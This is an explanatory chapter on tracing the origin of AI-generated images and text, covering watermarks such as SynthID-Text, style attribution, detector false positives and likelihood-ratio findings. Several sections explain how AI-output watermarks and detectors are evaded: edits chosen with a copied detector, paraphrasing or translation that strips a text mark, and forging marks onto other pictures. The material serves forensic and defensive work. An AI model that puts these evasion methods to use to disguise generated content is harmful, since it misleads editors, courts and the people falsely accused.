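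Suppose the source is a closed generator and the target is real photographs. An image can have a trace that editing removes, one that editing can't remove, or no trace. The numbers are invented.

| Images | Removable trace | Fixed trace | No trace | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Source, before editing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Source, edited to be as close as possible | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
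| The same, if every trace is removable | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |

For the second row, the distance is ½ · (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.80) = 0.8. A test that accepts only images without a trace reaches this gap, because it accepts 90% of the target and 10% of the source.

Editing can erase every removable trace. The same test then accepts 55% of the source images, and its gap falls to 0.35. A test that accepts every image without a fixed trace does slightly better. It accepts 95% of the target images and 55% of the source images, so its gap reaches the ceiling of 0.4. The best test for clean images may therefore not be the best for edited images. If every trace is removable, the edited source can match the target exactly, and no test can separate them.

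A gap of 0.4 can still be useful because, even after editing, the fixed trace is nine times as common in source images as in target images. Finding the trace is therefore good evidence that an image is a source image, though its absence is only weak evidence that it isn't.

The ceiling on passive tests is calculated for the worst possible edit. Accidental regeneration produces one particular distribution of images, which may be further from the target than the worst case, so a passive test may do better on ordinary files than the ceiling suggests. The last-tool problem, however, is close to the worst case. If the target is tool B and B regenerates the source images, the results are themselves outputs of B, and perhaps only their content distinguishes them from B's other pictures.

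The theorem also applies differently to detection and attribution. "AI-made" images come from a mixture of many generators, and the ceiling for the mixture is never higher than the weighted average of their individual ceilings. But whether it is easier to pass an image off as human-made or as the work of a particular generator depends on the distributions, so a robustness figure for one task can't be used for the other.

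Yao checked the theorem on 20 small artificial cases by computing both sides separately, and they agreed almost exactly. Nobody can yet do this for real images, because it would require knowing how common every possible image is. The ceiling for images regenerated by a particular tool is therefore unknown.

### What a public detector's scores reveal

Yao's second result concerns a different weakness. A detector can fail well below the ceiling if its answers let somebody build a copy of it. If the copy's scores are always within ε of the real ones, edits chosen with the copy achieve nearly as much as edits chosen with full access to the detector:

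average score reached ≥ best score reachable − 2ε − average shortfall in choosing the edits

With an ε of 0.01 and no shortfall, the loss is at most 0.02.

Yao tested this on detectors built on CLIP, using small changes to the pixels. In one case, edited photographs reached an "AI" score of 0.741, higher than the average of 0.679 for AI-generated images. Retraining raised the detector's accuracy on clean images from 51.7% to 86.9%, but the edits still succeeded at least 96.7% of the time.

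What the detector disclosed mattered more. When three CLIP-based detectors returned all their scores, the edits always succeeded. When the detectors could only say yes, say no or decline to answer, the success rate fell to between 0 and 9%. Limiting answers to yes or no, without the option to decline, didn't help the two detectors Yao tried it on. Yao warns that even the low figures don't prove the detectors are robust, since a different attack might do better.

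Edits chosen with a CLIP-based copy worked less well against a detector of another design. They made 45 of 117 AI images pass as real but none of 122 real images pass as AI-made.

The two results call for different remedies. Keeping a detector's scores private makes the detector harder to copy, but it can't restore information that editing has removed from the image. If the ceiling is low, only evidence from outside the pixels or a mark the provider placed in advance can help. Yao's image experiments used only small pixel changes, so they don't measure how regeneration affects passive tests.

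### Both approaches on the same images

Researchers have also compared watermark detectors and passive detectors directly, on four collections that each paired real images with AI-generated ones. They tested five passive and four watermark detectors with eight common edits and three kinds of deliberate attack. The watermark detectors consistently did better, with and without edits, even though the setup favoured the passive detectors, which had been trained on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images from the same collection as the test images.

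The comparison covers only detection and assumes that the generator marked its images. Two of the four watermarks, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, work only with particular models, so the researchers could test them on just one of the four collections.

The eight common edits were two kinds of compression, two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. None of them regenerates the picture, so the ranking might not hold for a file that has been through an outside tool. Three of the four watermarks were Tree-Ring, StegaStamp and a modified StegaStamp, the designs that lasted longest in Zhao and colleagues' regeneration tests, so a comparison that used fainter pixel marks could also come out differently.

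## Tracing generated text

An examiner has far less to work with in a text than in an image. Text loses its metadata when somebody pastes it elsewhere, and it has little room for a hidden signal. A watermark can shift the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 picture without anyone noticing, but a 150-word message has only about 200 tokens, and changing any of them changes the wording. People can also reword a text by hand, or have a chatbot do it in seconds, without changing the meaning.

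### A watermark in the choice of words

A text watermark works on the random draw that picks each token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in 2023. Before each token, the software takes four steps:

1. It combines one or more of the preceding tokens with a secret key and turns them into a number.
2. It uses the number to choose a favoured set of tokens, for example half of the vocabulary.
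3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every favoured token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

The favoured set keeps changing, so readers see no pattern. The bonus has more effect when the model has more choice. Suppose δ is 2 and the temperature is 1. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is favoured, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might start at 99.9%. If every other token were favoured and "Paris" were not, its probability would fall only to 99.3%. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that a larger bonus makes the watermark more robust but the text worse.

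The detector repeats the first two steps for every token in the text and counts how many were in their favoured sets. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the usual test. If g of the text's m tokens are favoured, and each favoured set contains a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (g − γm) / √(m · γ · (1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. With 200 tokens and half the vocabulary favoured, an unmarked text should have about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07.

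- If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score this high about once in 75,000 times.
- If somebody rewords the text and the count falls to 110, z is 10/7.07, or about 1.4. About one unmarked text in 11 would do as well.

A little rewording is enough to cause that drop. If the favoured set depends on the four preceding tokens, a token still counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are all unchanged. If somebody replaces one token in five at random, all five are unchanged with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the 30 extra favoured tokens shrink to about 10. If the set depends on only one preceding token, about 19 of the 30 survive and z is 2.7. But using fewer preceding tokens makes the same favoured sets come up more often, so the pattern is easier for an outsider to learn. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves longer stretches intact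 than this calculation assumes.

A long text can make up for a weak mark, because z grows with the square root of the length. At 55% favoured tokens, the reworded message would need about 1,800 tokens to reach a z of 4.2. The formula treats tokens as independent, but they aren't when a text repeats a phrase. The same tokens then follow the same context and get the same result every time, so a detector should count each combination of context and token only once.

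### SynthID-Text

Google marks the text of its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text, which uses a knockout tournament in place of the bonus. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain it with a three-round example:

1. The software turns the four preceding tokens and the key into a random seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary three scores of 0 or 1, one for each round.
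3. It draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
5. It pairs the four winners using the second-round scores and the last two using the third-round scores. The final winner becomes the next token.

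If the model is certain of the next token, all eight candidates are the same and the tournament has no effect. More generally, the average first-round score of a first-round winner is

1/2 + 1/4 · (1 − Σ p_i²)

where p_i is the probability of token i, and the part in brackets is the chance that two draws give different tokens. The average is 0.625 if the model has two equally likely options, but only 0.505 if one of two options has a probability of 99%.

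Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their tests. That implies about a billion candidates, but the software doesn't have to draw them because it can calculate the winner's probabilities directly. To test a text, the detector averages the scores of all its tokens. A 200-token text has 6,000 scores. Without a watermark, their average should be 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so an average of 0.527 already gives a z of about 4.2.

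When each match has two candidates, the watermark doesn't change a token's average chance of being chosen across all possible seeds. Google checked the effect on quality by comparing watermarked and unwatermarked answers among nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, neither statistically significant. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

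In texts of the same length, and at a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, an earlier watermarking method that also preserves text quality. Its advantage was greatest at low temperatures, where the model's output is less random. The detector can also give no verdict when a score is unclear.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits and paraphrasing weaken the watermark. They also note that larger, more advanced models and models trained on human feedback tend to assign a high probability to one next token. Text watermarks may therefore become harder to detect as models improve, even in unedited text.

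### Reading the mark without the model

None of these tests runs the language model. *WaterJudge* (2024) points out that scoring a text takes only the tokenizer and the hashing function, which turns the preceding tokens into a number. In a keyed scheme, the examiner also needs the key. A text watermark can therefore outlast its generator more easily than an image watermark in the starting noise, which the examiner has to recover by inversion. But the examiner needs the right tokenizer. If another one splits the words differently, the detector looks up the wrong favoured sets and the count falls towards chance.

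Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, but an examiner can't identify Gemini's text with the code alone. Other developers can use the code with their own keys, and an examiner would need each developer's key. Google's public detection site doesn't cover text.

An examiner who has the key should prefer the plain average to a detector trained on examples. Google's researchers also proposed a trained detector, but *TextSeal* (2026) avoids it because the detector's results depend on the training texts. *TextSeal* adds that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. The plain average needs no training examples, and its false positive rate can be calculated from the formula.

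A provider may mark only some of its output. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that needs no key. It involves sending prompts to a running model and checking the responses for the statistical effects of a watermark. The test reliably detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B but found no sign of it in the developer API for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This agreed with Google's statement that it had introduced the mark in the Gemini website and app. Text from the API at that time would have had no mark to find. Because the test needs a running model, somebody has to carry it out before the service closes.

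### Matching text against the provider's log

A provider that logs everything its model writes can compare a suspicious text with the log. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a remedy for paraphrasing. A program turns each logged output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the suspicious text, and looks for the closest match. Texts with the same meaning have similar numbers even if they share few phrases, so the program can still find a match after rewording has removed a watermark.

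The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites research in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of log matching by 75%. The survey does not settle whether the paraphrases had lost the original meaning or the program had failed to recognise it.

A match in meaning can also be a coincidence. Thousands of people have explained photosynthesis in a paragraph, and a large log will contain something close to each of their explanations. A match is much stronger evidence if the text contains an unusual combination of details or an invented name.

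Even a true match does not show who wrote the text first. If a student pastes in an essay and asks the model to correct the grammar, the log will contain an output almost identical to the student's own work. The provider can tell the difference only if it also stored the prompt.

Storage is less of a problem for text than for video, since a billion responses of 2 kilobytes each take up only 2 terabytes. As with images, privacy is the greater obstacle, and users may have a legal right to have their conversations erased. Once the provider deletes the log, the method stops working. An outsider can still search published text for a near match, but most chatbot output is never published.

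### Recognising a model by its style

Without a mark or a log, an examiner can compare the text's wording with samples from known models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* on five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the same prompts, then trained a neural network on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on another 1,000 per model. The network identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

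To find out what the network relied on, they removed parts of the text and trained it again:

| What was left of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice therefore accounts for much of the result. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". An examiner still has most of the evidence when text has been pasted from a chatbot without its formatting.

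Sun and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the responses. The network still identified the original model for 91.4% of the paraphrases, 91.8% of the translations into Chinese and 58.1% of the one-paragraph summaries. The models evidently differ in the content of their responses as well as the wording.

These figures come from networks trained on text that had been rewritten in the same way. After a generator shuts down, an examiner can copy the method by running its archived outputs through the suspected rewriting tool and training a network on the results. Accuracy will probably be lower if nobody knows which tool rewrote the text.

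Two of the five models have already been retired, Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). An examiner who needs reference texts from either model now has to rely on whatever outputs people saved.

### Later versions and unlisted authors

Two studies from 2026 tested attribution under conditions closer to those an examiner faces. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained their attribution method, ATLAS, on text from one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and tested it on text from three later versions of each. The texts were 90 to 220 words long.

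ATLAS adapts a small language model to imitate each of the five families. For every token in the queried text, it compares the probabilities that the five adapted models assign. It limits how much any single token can contribute, so a few unusual words can't decide the result, and then picks the family with the highest average. The table compares ATLAS with Sun and colleagues' method on the same texts.

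| Test texts | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, familiar kinds of writing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Same versions, new kinds of writing | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Later versions, familiar kinds of writing | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Later versions, new kinds of writing | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The change of version did far more damage than the change of subject. After a closure, the problem is often reversed, because the text comes from a retired version and only its successors still run. Ko and colleagues didn't test this case, but their results suggest that a successor's output is a poor substitute for archived text from the right version.

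ATLAS always assigns a text to one of its five families, even when the text's author isn't in any of them. When Sun and colleagues trained their own network without Grok, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT.

A model trained on another company's output can pick up the style of that company's model, which makes its text harder to trace. Ko and colleagues tested six models whose developers had trained them on text from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Limited to those three families, ATLAS attributed most of each model's texts to the family that had supplied the training text. It also attributed 85.2% of the texts from Kimi K2.6 to Claude and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. These results show that a text can resemble Claude's writing without coming from Claude, but they don't prove that Kimi K2.6 was trained on Claude's output or DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GPT's.

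Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, allowed the answer "unknown". They had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words, then left one model at a time out of training and checked whether each method would label that model's books "unknown". A classifier based on short word sequences scored 0.96 out of 1 on books by the models it was trained on but only 0.28 on books by the left-out model.

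Their own method, TRACE, passes a book through GPT-2, a small, old language model, and records how uncertain GPT-2 is before each token. It then maps how often each level of uncertainty follows another and compares the map with those of known authors. One version scored 0.91 on known models and 0.58 on missing ones. It also rejected all the books by ten human authors. That is the best result here for telling human from AI writing, but it applies to whole books. Shetty and colleagues say adapting TRACE to texts of fewer than 10,000 tokens remains an open problem.

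The style of an ordinary message or article can usually narrow its source to a model family at most. Sun and colleagues' network distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 only 59.8% of the time. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written code, also tests attribution to families, because naming individual models becomes less practical as their number grows.

### Text that several models have reworded

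Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, studied how attribution changes when a tool rewords a text three times in a row. They trained several classifiers on the original texts, which were written by humans and six language models. The table shows the average score, out of 1, of the classifier that did best on unaltered text.

| Rewording tool | Original | After one round | After two | After three |
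|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2, an older Google model | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper, which rewords whole passages | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus, which rewords one sentence at a time | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the drop in the classifier's score came in the first round of rewording. After ChatGPT or PaLM 2 had reworded a text, the classifier mostly attributed it to that tool, whoever had written the original, which is another example of the last-tool problem. On news articles reworded by ChatGPT, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.26 when the original author counted as the right answer, but only to 0.65 when ChatGPT did. With ChatGPT as the right answer, the score stayed at about 0.65 through two more rounds.

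These results look much worse than Sun and colleagues' 91.4% for paraphrased text. The main reason is probably that Tripto and colleagues trained their classifiers only on unaltered text. The texts in their test also continued the same openings, so their content had less room to differ.

Neither study passed a text through a series of different models. Suppose that model A writes an article, B translates it and C shortens it. An examiner is most likely to find C's watermark and style, because C chose the final words. A's watermark has almost certainly gone, because the translation replaced every token. A's selection of facts may remain, and perhaps their order, but shortening removes much of that too. The impossibility theorem for watermarks doesn't rule out tracing a text by its content, which worked in the two-candidate tests described earlier.

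An examiner could reconstruct the whole chain from logs. C's log would contain the text it received, which should match an output in B's log, and B's input should match an output in A's. If B's provider has deleted its log, the examiner has to compare C's input with A's outputs in a different language, which makes chance matches harder to rule out.

Before naming an origin, the examiner has to decide what the word means. Tripto and colleagues describe two views in the research. Work on detecting paraphrased text usually assumes that the original author is still the author. Researchers who use paraphrasing to produce AI text for their datasets assume that the rewording tool has become the author. Tripto and colleagues conclude that the right answer depends on the purpose. If a person gave model A the five points to cover in the article, there are at least three possible answers:

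| Meaning of "origin" | Answer | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas | The person | Notes, or the prompt in A's log |
| The first draft | A | A saved draft or A's log |
| The last wording | C | C's watermark, style or log |

Someone investigating a false claim in the article needs to know whether the person supplied it or A invented it. A publisher that bans AI-written prose may care only that a model chose the words. A report that names C as "the source" could mislead the investigator even if it satisfies the publisher, so it should specify which origin "the source" refers to.

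### Human writing mistaken for AI text

Both ATLAS and the network from Sun and colleagues have only models as possible answers, so they would attribute a text to one even if a person wrote it alone. If an examiner doesn't know whether a model was involved, the worst mistake is to accuse someone who didn't use one.

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A common measure is perplexity:

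perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, and m is the number of tokens. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models favour likely words. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple sentences, so their text can score low too. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers.

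The most extensive recent figures come from Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing by native speakers. The figures below are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Park and colleagues treat these as human-written because they predate wide use of ChatGPT, so any manuscript flagged as AI-generated counts as a false positive.

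| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On the same manuscripts, one detector could flag every manuscript as AI-generated while another flagged almost none. Human editing raised the false positive rate of some detectors and lowered that of others, though the authors and the content hadn't changed. Park and colleagues used each detector as released, and a threshold set on academic writing might have given better results. They didn't include manuscripts by native speakers, so the figures don't show how much of the problem is specific to non-native writers.

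A low false positive rate doesn't make a detector useful, since one that never flags anything has a rate of zero. Ko and colleagues tested Binoculars on short texts by recent models and human writers. Its AUROC was 0.71, and it fell to 0.58 on later versions of the models and new kinds of writing. Guessing gives 0.50. Binoculars may rarely flag a human academic's work, but with a strict threshold it would also miss most of the AI writing in texts like these.

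Turnitin says that its detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports this, along with anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' work for AI text. It also explains that such an accusation is hard to answer because an AI detector gives only a label and a score, which the writer cannot check, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage.

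Watermark tests have a great advantage here because the key chooses the favoured tokens at random, so a writer's vocabulary and fluency should not affect the false positive rate, except through repeated phrases. But a genuine watermark can still lead to a false accusation. If somebody writes a letter and asks a chatbot to correct the English, the chatbot regenerates the whole letter and may leave its mark in every sentence. The detector would correctly identify the chatbot as the source of the final wording, but the ideas and first draft would be the writer's.

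## Turning the test results into a finding

Most examinations produce several results of unequal strength, and some of them may conflict. The examiner can put them on a common scale with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two competing explanations:

LR = P(result if explanation 1 is true) / P(result if explanation 2 is true)

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

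SynthID-O detects 99.72% of marked images and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones, so a positive result is about 997 times as likely for a marked image as for an unmarked one (0.9972 / 0.001). The odds that the image is marked are this ratio multiplied by the odds before the test, so they are 997 to 1 only if the starting odds were even. The starting odds come from everything else known about the file, such as who posted it. An examiner can report the ratio alone and leave the starting odds to the editor or the court, who may know more about the circumstances.

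The likelihood ratio also depends on which explanations the examiner compares. A score close to 1 from AEDR, the autoencoder test, is strong evidence that an image came from the suspected generator rather than a camera. But if the alternative is another generator with the same autoencoder, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score doesn't help the examiner choose between them.

### When the detector finds nothing

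Suppose that, before testing an image, the examiner thinks there is a 10% chance it came from a tool that adds SynthID, a 40% chance it came from another AI tool and a 50% chance it isn't AI-generated. The table applies SynthID-O's rates to a "not detected" result. The public site's rates may differ.

| Origin | Before the test | Chance of "not detected" | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
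| Marking tool | 10% | 0.28% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Other AI | 40% | 99.9% | 39.96% | 44.4% |
| Not AI | 50% | 99.9% | 49.95% | 55.5% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 89.94%. The probability of AI falls only from 50% to about 44%. The test has almost ruled out the marking tool, but it can't help choose between other AI and a camera because both were equally likely to give this result.

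If edits have cut the detection rate to 50%, a negative result lowers the probability that the item is AI-generated only to 47%, and there is still a 5% chance that it came from the marking tool. A negative result lowers the probability of AI more when the marking tool is the most likely source. If the starting probabilities were 80% for the marking tool, 10% for another AI generator and 10% for no AI, a negative result at the original detection rate would lower the probability of AI from 90% to 51%.

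### When the detector finds a mark

With the original starting probabilities, a positive result raises the chance that the image came from the marking tool from 10% to 99.1%. The answer changes a lot if such images are rare:

| Probability of the marking tool before the test | After a positive result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

The lower rows matter most for bulk screening. If a picture desk checks 100,000 photographs and 100 of them have a mark, it should expect about 100 correct alarms and 100 false ones. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would raise even the bottom row to 99%, if it found just as many genuine marks.

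### Tests that fail together

An examiner can multiply the likelihood ratios from two tests only if, under each explanation of the image's origin, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other's result. Suppose a classifier and an autoencoder test each accept 90% of generator A's images and 5% of other generators' images. An acceptance from either test has a likelihood ratio of 18, so multiplying the two gives 324. But another generator that reuses A's decoder may pass both tests, so 324 may overstate the evidence for A.

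If 80% of the images that wrongly pass the classifier also pass the autoencoder test, then 4% of other generators' images pass both. If 85% of A's images pass both, the correct ratio is

0.85 / 0.04 ≈ 21

so the extra test has added very little. From a starting probability of 10%, the classifier alone gives 67% for A, the correct combination gives 70%, and the mistaken multiplication gives 97%. (These rates are invented.) To find the real ones, an examiner can run both tests on the same reference images, edited in the same way as the file, and count how many pass both.

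| Results that seem to agree | Shared cause |
|---|---|
| Google's site and OpenAI's page both find OpenAI's SynthID mark | They read the same watermark |
| Two detectors flag a text as AI-written | Both may respond to predictable wording |
| A detector finds no watermark and a classifier finds no trace of A | One regeneration can remove both |
| A file has a company's manifest and its watermark | Editing a real photograph with the company's tool can produce both |

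In the last case, ordinary damage and forgery affect the two results differently, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone that the company's tool handled the file. Having both results rather than one adds little evidence that AI invented the scene.

### When metadata and watermark disagree

A manifest and a watermark can also point in different directions. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, study what they call the Integrity Clash, in which a valid manifest omits any mention of AI but the pixels contain an AI watermark. Neither check uses the other's result, so the file passes both. They divide files into four combinations:

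| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Their name | What an examiner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent Zone | Nothing about the origin |
| No | Yes | Fragile Provenance | An AI tool probably made or edited the file |
| Yes | No | Authenticated Content | The manifest's account stands, but nothing else confirms it |
| Yes | Yes | Verified Synthetic if the manifest discloses AI, Authenticated Fake if it doesn't | The signals agree, or the history needs investigation |

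To test the clash, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images and watermarked them with Meta's Pixel Seal. They signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the AI model and another with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. The Content Credentials checking site displayed the same picture as AI-generated with the first manifest and as human-edited with the second. Its only warning was that the research certificate was unrecognised.

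Their proposed cross-check validates the manifest, checks it for an AI disclosure and runs the watermark detector. It raises an alarm if a valid manifest contains no AI disclosure but at least about 75% of the watermark's 256 bits are correct. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

That perfect score comes from one robust watermark under controlled conditions. The test included no files with a valid manifest and no watermark, and even its unmarked images were AI-generated, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate for real photographs. Nemecek and colleagues warn that if the watermark degrades below the threshold, the cross-check can't detect a misleading manifest.

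"Authenticated Fake" is too strong a name for some of these files. If somebody generated a picture with AI and then edited it, the manifest's record of the edit and the AI watermark can both be correct. The manifest is then incomplete, but it contradicts the watermark only if it also records the picture as captured by a camera.

A matching file hash helps explain a conflict because it shows that any watermark was already in the pixels when the tool signed the file. The picture may have come from an AI generator or passed through an AI editor before signing. Somebody may also have copied the watermark onto it, the detection may be a false positive, or the signing device may have had a fault like Nikon's. An examiner should check whether the recorded history goes back to the picture's creation and ask for the camera's original file, if there is supposed to be one.

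### Marks copied onto other pictures

A detector's false positive rate normally covers only ordinary unmarked images, not deliberate forgeries. People can copy some watermarks from an AI-generated image to an unrelated picture. This could make an authentic photograph look AI-generated, or attribute harmful content to a company that had no part in making it.

Forgery limits the likelihood ratio, however low the detector's false positive rate. If 1 in 100 disputed pictures without a genuine mark had a copied one that the detector accepted, SynthID-O's ratio of 997 would fall to about 91. Even a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would have a ratio of only about 100. The true share of copied marks is unknown and probably varies with how much a forger stands to gain, so an examiner should calculate the ratio for several values.

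Some watermarks can reveal a copy because they are tied to what the picture shows. In *Reject and Report*, Wang and colleagues describe one called Tripwire-WM, which extends PRC and Gaussian Shading++. Those schemes use only the signs of the starting noise values, so Tripwire-WM can store a description of the picture in their sizes:

1. The program generates a draft image from the marked noise, and a secret neural network reduces the draft to a 128-bit description.
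2. The program adds error correction and encrypts the result. For each encrypted 0 it leaves a noise value's size alone, and for each 1 it swaps a small size for a large one or the reverse.
3. It generates the final image from the adjusted noise.

The swap follows the bell curve, so the sizes remain as random as before. If F(a) is the share of sizes below a, the program replaces a with the size a′ for which

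F(a′) = 1 − F(a)

The detector recovers the description stored in the mark and compares it with a new description of the picture being tested. A mark copied from another picture still contains that picture's description.

| Watermark | Stored description | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Not checked | Unwatermarked |
| Found | Matches the picture | Watermarked |
| Found | Unreadable, probably because of heavy processing | Unverified |
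| Found | Doesn't match, or somebody appears to have replaced it | Forged |

In tests with forgeries made using the provider's own model, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the marks copied onto existing pictures, while SemBind, an earlier design, accepted up to 55.0%. When the copied mark was on a newly generated picture, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8% and SemBind up to 46.2%. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine images. One detector that looks for forgery without any stored description did much worse. It flagged only about 20 to 24% of the newly generated forgeries, but wrongly flagged at least 96.8% of blurred genuine images.

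Wang and colleagues count an altered image as genuine only if its content stays the same. An honest edit that replaces most of a scene might therefore be labelled "Forged". An examiner should read that verdict as evidence that the mark was made for a different picture. The detector also recovers the number of the original generation, which could lead the examiner to that image if the provider kept suitable records.

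After a closure, the test needs the key, the secret network and a model for inversion. It also has to be in place from the start, and it roughly doubles the time to generate each image.

### Choosing the wording

A finding should make clear which step in the file's history it concerns. The table lists statements roughly from most to least specific.

| Defensible wording | Evidence required | What remains open |
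|---|---|---|
| "Signed by X no later than time T" | A matching file hash, a valid signature, a trusted certificate and a trusted timestamp | Whether the signed statements are true |
| "Carries X's watermark" | A positive result at a stated false positive rate, with no sign of forgery | Whether X's tool invented the scene or edited it |
| "Probably derived from picture P" | A trait or distinctive shared details, evidence of direction and an estimate of chance matches | Any steps in between |
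| "Best match is generator G among those tested" | A test that can answer "unknown", checked on images with similar edits | Untested generators and earlier tools |
| "Consistent with family Y" | A positive family test and a list of the families it excluded | Untested families and earlier tools |
| "Origin not determined" | A list of the tests, their results and the reasons they were inconclusive | Every possible origin that the tests did not exclude |

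A file can be "consistent with" many generator families at once, so the phrase is useful only if the reader also learns which alternatives the test excluded.

### A regenerated picture with a faint mark

A magazine wants to know where a picture of a harbour came from. It has no manifest, and Google's site finds no watermark. A classifier and an autoencoder test both point to tool B, but the examiner treats them as little more than one piece of evidence because they share a likely cause of error. They suggest that B made the latest version. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

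Company A has closed, but somebody kept its watermark detector. The detector gives the file a weak score that only 1% of unmarked pictures reach. To estimate how often a picture with a damaged mark would reach that score, the examiner passes 500 archived pictures from A through B, and 200 reach it. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.01, or 40. If A made 5% of similar pictures in circulation, the probability that this one derives from A's output rises from 5% to 68%, which is enough for a lead.

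A search of a million other pictures then finds one candidate, P, with the same boat and quay. Suppose the true parent has a 50% chance of being in the pool and the search would recognise it 60% of the time. One unrelated picture in ten million would look equally similar, so the pool should contain an average of 0.1 such pictures. The two explanations for the match have these weights:

- The search found the parent: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
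- It missed the parent and found a lookalike: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

P is therefore the parent with a probability of 0.30 / 0.37, or about 81%.

A's detector finds a clear mark in P, so the faint mark in the magazine's file supports the link. If P is the parent, the file has a 40% chance of a score this high. If another picture is the parent, the chance is only about 3%, because A made few of the alternatives:

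0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

This gives a ratio of about 14 and raises the probability that P is the parent from 81% to 98%. Multiplying is reasonable here because a chance resemblance between harbours has no obvious connection to a false alarm in the watermark test. If the parent had only a 10% chance of being in the pool, the final probability would be 90%.

The examiner has already used the faint mark to connect the file to P, so they can't count it again as separate evidence for A. The link to A depends mainly on P's clear mark. That mark also makes P more likely to be the file's ancestor than its descendant, since regeneration usually weakens a mark.

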